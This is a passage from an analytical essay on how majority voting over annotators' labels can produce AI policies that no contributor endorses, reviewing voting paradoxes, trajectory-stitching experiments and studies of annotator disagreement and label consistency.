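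Low support is more worrying when voters' preferences are not separable, as with the tennis court and the swimming pool, because voters can't express such preferences in separate votes. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that majority voting can then select an outcome that would lose to every other outcome in a head-to-head vote, or even one that every voter ranks last. They also report one such paradox in a real vote held on the Internet. The agent that grants all three remedies may likewise be everyone's last choice.

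It is hard to know how common such preferences are. With three propositions, a voter can rank the eight combinations in 40,320 ways. Only 384 of these rankings, less than 1%, keep the voter's preferred answer to each proposition the same whatever happens to the others. But this percentage treats every ranking as equally likely, and Brams and colleagues acknowledge that people don't choose their rankings at random.

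Laboratory experiments avoid the problem by assigning the preferences. In *Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda*, Grandi, Lang and colleagues put people in groups of seven to vote on two yes-or-no questions. Each person saw only their own payoffs for the four possible results. In each of four set-ups, one result would have beaten every other in a head-to-head vote, but groups chose it only 5% to 24% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking a result at random.

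These figures are weak evidence about ordinary groups, because the researchers chose most of the set-ups to be difficult. Linked preferences also don't explain every failure. In one set-up everyone's preferences were separable, and voting without mistakes would always have produced the right result, yet only 24% of groups reached it. One vote could change the outcome of each question, and up to a quarter of the participants voted against their own interests at least once. In the other three set-ups, if everyone had voted for the parts of their favourite result, the decision would have been bad but not rejected by everybody, since four people would have got their worst result and three their best.

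In another set-up, the winning combination could come closer to being rejected by everyone. Three people most wanted one package, three most wanted its exact opposite, and both camps ranked the other's package second. The seventh person wanted a mixture. If everyone voted for their favourite, the seventh person's votes would decide both questions and the mixture would win, although the other six preferred either package to it. On the first vote, however, 52% of groups chose the package that would have beaten each of the others head to head, so at least half avoided the mixture.

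When an answer could lead to either a participant's best result or their worst, 63% to 82% of participants chose it over the safer answer. Grandi and colleagues suggest that some of them identified their favourite combination and voted for each part of it. Annotators who answer linked questions one at a time may well do the same.

### Ostrogorski's paradox and estimates of frequency

Voting on whole packages can fail in the opposite way. The five annotators in the example of Anscombe's paradox would choose an agent that refuses all three requests over one that complies with all three, even though each request has a majority in favor of complying.

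This is *Ostrogorski's paradox*. Kelly gives a five-voter version with two candidates and credits the paradox to the political scientists Rae and Daudt (1976). They named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had argued against mixing issues in a single contest. So a company can't conclude that separate votes were a mistake merely because a different policy would have won a vote on whole policies.

Gehrlein and Merlin, in *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, calculate that the strict form of the paradox has a probability below 2% with three issues and a large electorate, and close to zero with four. They conclude that it is unlikely to be seen in a large real vote. Mbih and Valeu (2016) also calculate how often this paradox and Anscombe's occur under two standard models of random voting. All these results come from models rather than election records.

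Less is known about how often the doctrinal paradox occurs. Liu and Xia observe in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes* that researchers have studied the worst case at length but have estimated the paradox's likelihood for only a few simple models. The estimate depends heavily on the model. Suppose three judges are each equally likely to hold any of the four possible pairs of views about whether there was a contract and whether there was a breach. The majority then contradicts the law in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9%.

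In a very large group, chance has little influence. If 60% accept that there was a contract, 60% accept that there was a breach, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% accept both, so a contradiction is almost certain. If 80% accept each instead, 64% accept both, and a contradiction almost never happens. Hiring more annotators therefore makes each contradiction either nearly certain or nearly impossible, depending on what people think about the questions involved.

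### From voters to annotators

The arithmetic is the same when a developer takes separate majority votes on labels, grading criteria or principles, and again the separate totals don't show how many people support the combined result. Two annotators who would grant every remedy and one who would grant none produce the same totals as A, B and C, but two of them fully support the result.

If the same people answer every question, the vote totals give a minimum for the share who chose the whole winning combination. Anyone who did not choose it was in the minority at least once, so the share who did is at least 100% minus the sum of the minority shares. If three criteria each pass with 90% support, for example, at least 70% of the annotators voted for all three. This minimum falls quickly as questions are added. With 28 questions, the average majority must exceed 96% to guarantee that anyone chose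 the whole combination.

Developers often have less information than this. A voter in Los Angeles had all 28 propositions on one ballot and could consider how the three bonds fitted together. In the constitution project of Huang and colleagues, a typical participant judged only a small part of the statements, so nobody can count how many participants supported the final list. Even if they had all judged every statement, finding that nobody chose the exact list would mean as little as it did for the 28 propositions. It would be more useful to ask the same annotators a few closely linked questions, as with the three bonds, and then ask what they think of the winning combination.

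The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to annotation. All three bonds were close contests in which half the voters voted for everything or nothing, and party coalitions produced the 18% for the budget and NAFTA. Annotators who apply a shared guideline may agree far more often, so the 5.9% for the winning bonds is not an estimate of how many would support a combined policy. However, voters learn which propositions passed and can campaign to reverse them, while an annotator who labels a few hundred replies may never find out what the other annotators chose or how the finished agent behaves.

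## Experiments with stitched policies

Researchers can run a stitched policy and count how often it succeeds, whereas a record of votes doesn't show how the combined result would work in practice. Their experiments leave little doubt that a policy can do things no recording shows, and do them well by the researchers' own standard. The experiments provide much less evidence about what the people who made the recordings would think of the policy, partly because many of them used recordings made by software.

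### Stitching without an explicit join

Stitching usually relies on *temporal-difference learning*, which estimates the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one, as in the backward calculation for Dana's and Eli's chats. *Monte Carlo* methods use only what followed in the same recording, so in theory they can't join Dana's opening to Eli's ending. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues tested whether this limit holds for neural networks in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025). Their agents learned to carry boxes around a grid by trial and error over 500 million steps.

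In one test, the agent trained only on moving boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter. It then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which takes two familiar moves in a row. With one box, the temporal-difference agent succeeded almost every time, while the Monte Carlo agents did much worse than in training. With four boxes, even the temporal-difference agent's success rate fell to 0%.

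The extra failures came largely from states outside the training data. The agent should have brought all the boxes to the adjacent quarter before taking any further. If it carried one ahead too early, it left the boxes in an arrangement that had never occurred in training. The customer-service agent also faces a state missing from its training data when it considers a third remedy for a customer who already has two.

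Another test used only familiar arrangements. The agent trained with three boxes, one of which always started on its target, and then had to move all three onto their targets. Most of the Monte Carlo agents now did almost as well as in training, and larger networks narrowed the remaining gap for both kinds of method.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues' grid is a very simple environment, but this result suggests that a large network may combine experiences even when its training method has no step for doing so. That complicates the usual view, repeated in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), that temporal-difference methods can stitch and plain imitation can't. A developer therefore can't rule out a composite policy just by avoiding algorithms designed to stitch.

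### Routes through a maze

The largest gain from explicit joining comes from Baek and colleagues, who tested a simulated four-legged robot in a giant maze. The training data contained a million states, but only in short pieces of routes. Their program, Graph-Assisted Stitching, works in four steps:

1. A neural network learns to estimate the smallest number of steps between any two states.
2. The program groups states that are close by this measure, even if they come from different recordings.
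3. It links groups that are within a set number of steps of each other and searches this map for the shortest route to the goal.
4. A separate policy moves the robot from one group to the next.

Graph-Assisted Stitching scored 88.3 out of 100, while none of the seven other methods scored more than 1.0. In a medium-sized maze, where short pieces of route cover more of the journey, it scored 98.1 and the best of the other methods scored 96.0.

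Before building the map, the program discards states from which the recorded robot took a roundabout path. In the giant maze it kept only 8% of the states, which raised the score from 75.3 to 88.3. A detour in a maze wastes time, but a customer-service worker who reads a complaint back to the customer before acting also takes a less direct path, and may consider that step the most important part of the chat.

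*ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates new recordings instead of a map. It takes the end of one piece of a recording and looks elsewhere in the data for a state that should be a set number of steps away. It measures distance in estimated travel time, because a state that looks close may be behind a wall. It then proposes actions to fill the gap, predicts where they would lead, and revises them if they would miss the target. Its connections broke the simulated laws of motion 5.3% of the time, compared with 17.4% for a version that planned the states first and then worked out the actions.

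On five maze tasks, adding these recordings to the training data raised the average score of one standard learning algorithm from 15.4 to 30.1, and of another from 12.4 to 22.1. An older stitching program, DiffStitch, reached 18.1 and 13.9. The giant maze stayed mostly out of reach, with scores of 10.4 and 0. (Baek and colleagues' 88.3 comes from a different version of the task, so the figures aren't directly comparable.)

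### Two earlier programs

*DiffStitch* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) picks a recording with a low reward and one with a high reward, estimates how many steps lie between them, and generates the missing states, actions and rewards. It discards the generated data if a learned model of the environment predicts noticeably different states. Across nine sets of recordings of simulated robots walking, hopping and running, the new data raised the average scores of three learning algorithms by 3 to 5 points, from starting scores of 73 to 80.

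The generated data were useful only as a supplement to the original data. On one set of recordings of the running robot, the three algorithms scored between 91 and 94 when trained on the original data alone, and about zero when trained on the generated data alone.

Hepburn and Montana's 2022 program uses a cautious test of whether a state from another recording is likely enough to come next. Several learned models estimate the likelihood, and the lowest estimate for that state must exceed the highest estimate for the recorded next state. The improved trajectory then replaces the original in the training data.

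The gains depended on the quality of the recordings. For the hopping robot, imitating a mixture of expert and mediocre behaviour scored 62.3 before the rewriting and 94.8 after it, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. With expert recordings alone, the score rose only from 111.0 to 111.8. Partly or fully trained software agents had produced all of these recordings, so there were no human contributors who might have objected when the program replaced them.

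### Rewriting human demonstrations

Ren and colleagues' robot experiments are closer to the case of human annotators. People recorded 108 successful and 78 failed attempts at folding a sweater, and 179 successful and 59 failed attempts at putting a plate in a dish rack. Their program, NEEDLE, searches for pairs of recorded states that a short sequence of new actions, at most 23 steps long, could connect.

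Suppose one successful recording has 120 steps left, and another has 60 steps left from some later point. If 15 new actions can lead from the first recording to that point in the second, the connection saves 120 − (15 + 60) = 45 steps, so the program treats it as a candidate. A separate network, the *verifier*, then predicts whether the proposed actions will reach the target. The program also connects failed attempts to successful ones. It can't count steps saved in those cases, so it gives priority to the shortest way to finish.

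In 50 attempts per task, NEEDLE's success rate was higher than the best competing method's by 24 percentage points on the sweater and 18 on the dish rack. The competing policies often got stuck repeating a clumsy movement from the demonstrations, such as folding and unfolding the same sleeve. Presumably none of the demonstrators would have endorsed that either, so leaving recordings unstitched doesn't guarantee behaviour that people recognise as their own.

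Ren and colleagues also used recordings from robomimic, a public collection in which several people operate simulated robot arms. They took 40 successful demonstrations per task, half from the most skilled operators and half from the least skilled. Across three tasks, rewriting raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 points over ordinary imitation. On one of these tasks, Transport, the rate fell from 53.2% to 20.4% when the researchers added the same number of connections without the verifier. With a different collection of nearly optimal demonstrations, rewriting gained at most 4 points.

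These programs apply different tests before they join two pieces.

| Program | Is the join possible? | Is it worth making? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hepburn and Montana | The new next state is at least as likely as the recorded one | Its estimated value is higher |
| DiffStitch | A learned model predicts nearly the same states | It leads from a low-reward recording to a high-reward one |
| Graph-Assisted Stitching | The estimated travel time is short enough | It lies on the shortest route to the goal |
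| ASTRO | The travel time fits, and the predicted path stays close to the target | No separate test; later training favours high reward |
| NEEDLE | The verifier predicts that the actions reach the target | It shortens the path to success, or gives a failed attempt a way to succeed |

None of them tests whether the people in the recordings would accept the stitched policy. A higher value or a shorter path can measure their approval only if reward and speed are what they care about. If one demonstrator folds slowly to avoid stretching the wool, and the success criterion ignores stretching, NEEDLE may replace the slow part with someone else's faster one.

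### Several operators, one task

Research on mixed groups of operators mostly focuses on how skilled each person is. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), for example, describes a program that learns from people of varying proficiency by estimating each one's expertise. Its model can represent a person who performs the task badly, but it has no separate way to represent someone who performs a different task well.

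People can also differ in style without differing in skill. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) describes two people who fit a nut onto a peg. One reaches across the table and then down, and the other reaches down and then across. Neither would care which way the robot does it, but a policy trained on both people's demonstrations can fail by following one style for most of the movement and the other for a small part of it.

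Gandhi and colleagues trained policies on one operator's demonstrations and then added a few from someone else. The table gives success rates in percent for two of the operators they added. In the two nut tasks, Operator 1 also supplied the original demonstrations.

| Demonstrations added | Square nut | Round nut | Hammer in drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.7 | 13.3 | 24.7 |
| Operator 1 | 54.3 | 26.7 | 38.0 |
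| Operator 4 | 27.3 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Operator 4, after filtering | 37.3 | 13.3 | 4.0 |

In the hammer task, adding five demonstrations from Operator 4 to 25 from the original operator reduced the success rate from 24.7% to 4.0%. The operators varied in both style and skill, so these results don't separate the effects of the two.

The filter in the last row removes actions that differ from what the existing policy would do in familiar states, but accepts any action in unfamiliar ones. It undid most or all of the damage in the nut tasks but none in the hammer task.

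Gandhi and colleagues also used this measure while people were recording. Operators first watched the existing policy's demonstrations. As they recorded their own, a green light appeared for compatible actions and a red one for incompatible ones, and the program rejected a recording if too much of it was incompatible. New demonstrations collected this way improved success by up to 25%, whereas demonstrations collected without guidance could reduce it by 20%. But "compatible" here means similar to the actions of whoever recorded first, and later operators had no way to say whether the policy suited them.

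Combining demonstrations from skilled operators can also make a policy worse. Guo and colleagues, whose mixtures of experienced and inexperienced operators did worse than either group alone, also compared policies trained on 40 demonstrations from either one experienced operator or two. The odds of success within 25 seconds were about 1.8 times as high with a single operator. Mixing the experienced and inexperienced groups also hurt on a second task, moving a can, where a half-and-half dataset needed 9% more demonstrations than predicted.

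Their results also show how much the comparison between operators depends on the definition of success. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations from the experienced operators completed the nut task within 25 seconds in 55% of attempts, compared with 35% for policies trained on the inexperienced operators' demonstrations. With a 100-second limit, the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to five. Most of the gap at 25 seconds therefore reflected slowness rather than lower skill, and whoever set the time limit decided whether slowness counted as failure.

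### Shared goals and missing opinions

In all of these studies of human operators, everyone had the same task, so the researchers tested differences in skill, speed and style but not conflicting aims. Some of the maze data contain journeys to different destinations, and Baek and colleagues' program can reuse part of a journey to one place to reach another. But the user tells the robot where to go each time, so it never has to choose one destination for everybody.

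In all of these studies, researchers scored the stitched policy by a fixed reward, based on whether the robot reached the goal, the boxes stood on their targets, or the nut was on the peg, and didn't ask the contributors to judge it. If everyone shares that reward and cares about nothing else, behaviour that nobody demonstrated is an improvement, as the proofs about joining actions predict. The experiments support this for mazes and probably for sweaters. They can't show whether people with different aims would accept a stitched policy.

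Systems in which an operator can take over from the robot provide the closest thing to an opinion of the policy. *I3L* (2026) followed three operators as they corrected a robot hanging up mugs. Over three rounds, the cumulative share of the work that each operator took over fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for the first, from 34.6% to 19.9% for the second, and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. A takeover shows that the operator wanted the robot to do something else at that moment, but not whether the robot had made a mistake or a choice the operator disliked. Each operator had a separate training history, so the figures don't measure how people react to a policy built from several people's corrections.

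A more direct experiment would give two groups of demonstrators different aims, such as folding sweaters quickly and folding them without creases, and train one policy on all their recordings. Each person would then rate complete attempts by this policy and by one trained only on that person's own recordings, without knowing which policy had produced which attempt. Without the second policy for comparison, a low rating might mean only that the robot was clumsy.

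## Data from annotators and from models trained on them

Unlike the robot experiments, preference datasets contain opinions from the people who supplied the training data, but these are nearly always opinions about single replies. The proofs also predict trouble only when people disagree in particular patterns, and they assume that each person is consistent. Real annotators may not disagree in those patterns, and they may not be consistent.

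### How much annotators agree

Under Wagner's rule, Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if majorities average at least three-quarters of the annotators, but researchers more commonly report how often two annotators agree. If a share p of a large group is in the majority, two random members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 62.5% when p is three-quarters. If the agreement rate is below 62.5%, the average majority is therefore below three-quarters. If the rate is at least 75%, the condition is met, because the average majority is never smaller than the agreement rate.

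Published agreement rates fall on both sides of the rule's threshold. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two annotators agreed 56.0% of the time, and the average majority was 65.2%. These figures don't satisfy the rule, so the paradox is possible for judgments of persuasiveness, though a low agreement rate doesn't show that it occurs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of comparisons, reports agreement of 81% on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones for purely human labels. If these are rates at which two people agree, both satisfy the rule.

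Datasets with three labels per item make majorities look larger than they are. If three annotators chose between two labels by flipping coins, they would be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average majority would be three-quarters of the votes.

Agreement also depends on which replies annotators are shown. Two annotators can agree that one reply is better even though both dislike it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 15,000 people in five countries choose among replies that expressed different values, and put the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of people. On average, four answers sampled from one model included one with traditional values just 15% of the time. A grieving person who wants religious comfort may therefore have to choose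 between secular replies, and the label will show a preference for one of them.

### How often majorities form cycles

Measurements of majority cycles among annotators are scarce, mainly because, as Xiao and colleagues note, usually only one person labels each comparison. The available figures are instead for cycles within a single judge's preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, all since overtaken by newer models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified human evaluators struggled to keep their own preferences transitive on difficult comparisons.

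*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs a dataset full of cycles by switching criteria between comparisons, for example by comparing two replies on honesty and the next two on helpfulness. Something similar could happen by accident when different annotators label different pairs. The data would then contain a cycle even if no majority held those preferences.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) calculates that if every annotator ranks n replies at random, the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), for positive constants c₁ and c₂. With three annotators and three replies, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or one in 18. Real annotators don't rank at random, and any agreement among them makes cycles rarer.

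Someone could count the cycles in existing data. Zhang and colleagues released a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of replies. But counting cycles requires rankings, and a person who only picks a favourite doesn't reveal how they rank the others. The data OpenAI released from its collective alignment project may be more suitable, because each participant ranked four replies to every prompt they saw.

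### What annotators disagree about

HateXplain is a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the posts used for training. In the test set, the workers disagreed on 950 posts, and on 42.6% of these they were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

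The workers had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. On these boundary posts, pairs of workers who chose different labels highlighted about as many of the same words as pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted identical words and still disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that the workers read the posts the same way but set different thresholds for hate. The researchers acknowledge that a two-to-one split may also mean one worker misread the post.

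If the workers differ only in their thresholds, and a strict worker is strict about every post, they can be ordered from strict to lenient, and List and Pettit showed that this kind of ordering is harmless for majority voting. The workers on the lenient side may still be unhappy with many of the labels, but not everybody rejects the labels.

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model to classify the posts. They trained one on majority labels and another on the proportions of the three labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 workers, and its answer was the average of these outputs.

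| Training labels | Accuracy where workers agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Separate workers | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

The paper treats the fall in accuracy as a failure of all three methods, but it measures accuracy against the majority label, which one of the three workers rejected. A worker picked at random from a two-to-one split would match that label only 67% of the time, so 58% is less alarming than it looks. The difference in confidence is more informative, because the majority labels didn't show the model that people had disagreed. These models classify posts one at a time, so they can't show whether separate majorities conflict.

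The impossibility proofs assume linked questions, about which there is less evidence. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A reply can be accurate, refer the user to a doctor or reduce the user's anxiety, and annotators who rank these principles differently prefer different replies. If annotators ranked the three principles in three different orders, the majority preferences could form a cycle. Buyl and colleagues measured how annotators implicitly ranked conflicting principles in two public safety datasets, and found that they often used their discretion arbitrarily. The labels record which reply an annotator preferred but not the annotator's verdict on each principle, so they can't directly reveal a doctrinal paradox.

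Buyl and colleagues also found that a reward model can closely match the annotators' priorities while a language model trained by reinforcement learning may not. The policy may therefore differ from what the annotators wanted even if the developer combines their judgments well.

### Prompts with several acceptable answers

People who disagree about the best reply may still accept the one that wins. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI-written replies to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the three replies to each prompt and could mark any number as acceptable. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority, so choosing a single winner would have discarded at least one reply that most of the judges accepted.

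Chua and colleagues attribute this pattern to coexisting cultural and practical perspectives. The written reasons support this explanation for some prompts, but the 79% adds little support. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved replies. The number of replies each person accepted per prompt is also close to what chance would produce.

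| Replies accepted | Times observed | Expected from random acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 14 |
| One | 90 | 77 |
| Two | 140 | 142 |
| All three | 85 | 88 |

The top row is the most relevant to universal rejection. Participants rejected every reply only 6 times out of 321 (1.9%). Only one prompt had no reply that a majority accepted, so there was at most one prompt on which all three people could have rejected every reply.

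A policy that always gave the most accepted reply would have satisfied these participants 89% of the time. This figure is inflated because the same people chose the winners and judged them, and random acceptance would have given 86%. Whether they would accept the whole policy depends on how many bad replies they tolerate. If a person accepts each reply with a probability of 89%, independently of the others, the chance that they accept 20 in a row is about 10%. Almost everyone would then find some reply unacceptable, even if each reply is popular, although few people would reject a chatbot for a single poor answer.

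### Whether the labels are preferences

All of this assumes that a label expresses what the annotator thinks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* by finding pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful requests are. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, so a minority of more consistent annotators who rated many pairs must have lowered the overall figure.

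In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person gave different scores to an identical reply to an identical prompt. One annotator scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the annotator had no real opinion in 25 of these cases and formed one on the spot in 14. In PluriHarms, three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and zero to a reworded version.

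These inconsistencies don't fully cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether responses are preferences before combining them. But the filter may also remove genuine opinions. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select severe annotators. The researchers leave open whether the filtering would improve a reward model.

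In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose between two texts, then secretly swapped their choices. They did not notice 91% of the swaps.

If labels are this unstable, a policy can contradict every annotator's labels without all of them rejecting it. A policy that matches people's labels may also fail to match anything they would stand by later. Asking annotators to approve the finished policy doesn't entirely solve the problem, because Wu's result suggests that people may accept a choice merely because someone presents it as theirs. A convincing survey would have to ask the same people more than once and vary the wording.

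### Training on conflicting labels

Two studies from 2026 trained policies on conflicting preferences, one with simulated annotators and the other with people. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, used simulated users with different goals but a shared strong aversion to the same unsafe actions. They prove that if the shared penalty is large enough, every user prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one, and a single reward model trained on unlimited data ranks them the same way. This is consistent with the Borda result that an unrestricted reward preserves unanimous preferences.

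The users' separate goals cause more trouble. Lin and Brown prove that if one type of user supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the reward ranks every trajectory as that type does. With ten trajectories, a share above 90% is always enough. In an experiment on simulated robots, the majority supplied ten times as much data as the other users. The learned reward still favoured safe behaviour but rewarded the majority's goal (for example, standing still rather than running) too much. Such unbalanced data favour one group, which then has good reason to endorse the result.

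Lin and Brown instead learn a separate skill for each kind of preference and train a higher-level policy to combine the skills for a new task. This composite policy greatly reduced unsafe behaviour and performed about as well on the tasks as policies trained with the true safety signal. The shared rule in these experiments forbids particular actions in particular states, so a policy made of safe steps is safe. But the customer-service annotators' rule forbids granting all three remedies, each of which is harmless by itself, so skills that each respect the rule can still break it when combined.

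Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, used crowdworkers' comparisons of clips of simulated robots walking, running or navigating mazes. They replaced the single reward model with four "experts" and a network that weights the experts for each clip. The experts are supposed to learn different criteria, such as smoothness or speed. The method had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks, but not the highest score on every task.

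To test robustness, Yuan and colleagues varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 and, separately, reversed an extra 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. These reversals simulated errors on top of the real disagreements among human annotators. The weights depend on the clip, not the annotator, so the method still produces one score for everybody. The researchers judged the final policies by the benchmarks' own measures, such as whether the robot reached its goal. A high benchmark score therefore shows that the method coped with conflicting labels, but not that the annotators liked what the robot did.

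### What contributors have said about the result

Projects that invite the public to shape AI systems usually ask for opinions before there is a finished system to judge. Participants in Huang and colleagues' constitution project, for example, voted on statements before the model existed. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) later used that constitution to evaluate models trained on PRISM, with the labels weighted to represent the US population. This measures whether a model follows the written principles, not whether the people who voted for them would approve of the model.

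*OpenAI x DFT* describes a project in which 500 Americans helped to build a "moral graph", a map of the values that a chatbot should apply. Republicans and Democrats came to agree on values for responding to requests for advice about abortion, despite their different views on abortion. That is encouraging, but people who agree on a value can still disagree widely about what a model does with it.

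OpenAI's update on its grant programme for democratic input contains clearer evidence of rejection. One team held discussions about rules for AI assistants, and in every session a small group thought it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Majority voting produced rules that this group strongly opposed. However, the participants were judging written rules, and the majority presumably approved of the ones that passed.

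In its collective alignment project, OpenAI compared people's rankings of replies with those of a model told to apply the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The participants each saw between 5 and 20 prompts and did not read the Spec, so the result doesn't show that they approve of it. The agreement may also partly reflect the model's earlier training on human preference data rather than the Spec itself.

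Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) came closer in *CoVal* by going back to the contributors. In the original study, people ranked replies and rated criteria for a good reply, including some they wrote themselves. These criteria sometimes conflicted. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another was to include the Islamic context. The researchers later had a language model revise the most popular reply to each of 140 prompts up to three times, adding one of the pooled criteria each time. They also made a version with only general improvements.

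Of the original participants, 685 returned to rank these three versions, along with 297 new people. The reply that scored higher on the pooled criteria won a little over 60% of the individual comparisons. The replies combined several people's wishes, and returning participants tended to prefer those that satisfied more of these wishes. But a ranking doesn't show which of the three replies, if any, a person finds acceptable. The participants also judged single replies from a language model that had not been trained on their criteria.

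None of these studies comes close to showing that every contributor rejects a trained policy. Yuan and colleagues trained policies on human labels but did not ask the annotators about them. Hitzig and colleagues asked the contributors but did not train a policy. A study would have to do both, and show the contributors enough of the policy's behaviour for them to judge how its parts fit together.

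## When missing endorsement is a defect

A company that hires people to label data doesn't normally promise them a product they will like, so a trained policy wouldn't necessarily be defective even if a study found that every contributor rejected it. Whether their rejection points to a fault depends on what their judgments were supposed to contribute.

### Three roles for annotators

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may *extend* the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to settle. They may supply *evidence*, for instance about whether a medical answer is correct. Or they may have *authority*, so that their decision gives the designers a reason to act whether or not it is correct, as a legislature's vote does.

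When annotators only extend the designers' judgments, the designers can overrule them at will. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators. If all of those annotators rejected the finished policy, that would not in itself be a defect, because the designers' endorsement is the one that counts. But a company that chooses annotators because they judge as it does should expect to dislike what they all dislike. If the company in the running example agrees with A, B and C that granting all three remedies is too much, the generous agent is defective by the company's own standard.

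Annotators' rejection of a policy is stronger evidence against it when the policy is meant to reflect a community's views than when it is meant to get facts right. If a policy is supposed to match a community's sense of what is offensive, and a representative sample of that community rejects it, the policy has almost certainly failed to do so. If the question is whether a dose of medicine is safe, the annotators' rejection still counts against the policy, but better evidence can outweigh it.

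Annotators don't gain authority just by being paid to label. Coyne argues that they can have it only as a random or representative group, and probably only if the company agrees to let them decide. Most annotators therefore have none. The Americans who voted on the constitution in Huang and colleagues' project come closer to having it, though Coyne thinks that project probably mixed authority with evidence. If people in that position all rejected the result, the company could hardly claim to be acting on their authority.

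Coyne recommends giving each kind of question its own annotators and instructions. The designers' judgment would settle matters of tone, evidence would settle accuracy and offensiveness, and a representative group would decide how to handle political controversies. This is sensible for each part, but the resulting policy is composite by design, and none of the people involved judges the whole. Coyne acknowledges that somebody must still decide how much each part counts, and suggests asking which of the three roles fits that decision too.

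### How everyone can be wrong

The comments under a forum post, *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, mention a toy case in which two people each see one coin toss in private. If we add a third person and all three coins land heads, each person has seen one head and gives the other two coins a 25% chance of both being heads. All three would bet against "three heads", though they would know it was true as soon as they compared notes. A system that combined what they had seen would correctly reach the conclusion that each of them rejected.

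The two annotators who both reject sending a gift to an angry customer may be in the same position. Perhaps A has seen hundreds of such gifts and knows that they usually work, while B knows how much money the company makes from a customer who stays. Then A is right about the chances and B about the stakes, and the company should send the gift. But if B knows the chances and A knows the stakes, the gift is a worse idea than either of them thinks. The averaged figures are the same in both cases, so someone has to find out which annotator knows what. And if the stakes are simply how much each annotator cares about keeping the customer, B has no fact to be right about, and this defence of the gift fails.

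### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

Condorcet's jury theorem gives a more general reason to trust combined judgments. If each voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than one voter and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, use the theorem to work out whether a group like the court is right more often when it votes on the premises or directly on the conclusion.

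Under the earlier guideline, a chatbot should refuse exactly when a request is illegal and an answer would be of real help. Suppose each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, and each annotator judges each premise correctly 65% of the time. With three annotators and both premises true, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A majority is right about a given premise if all three annotators are right (0.65³ = 0.275) or exactly two are (3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.444). The total is 0.718.
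2. A vote on the premises leads to a refusal, which is correct, if both majorities are right. The probability is 0.718² = 0.516.
3. A single annotator accepts both premises with probability 0.65² = 0.4225, and so votes to refuse less than half the time. The probability that at least two of the three vote to refuse is 0.385.

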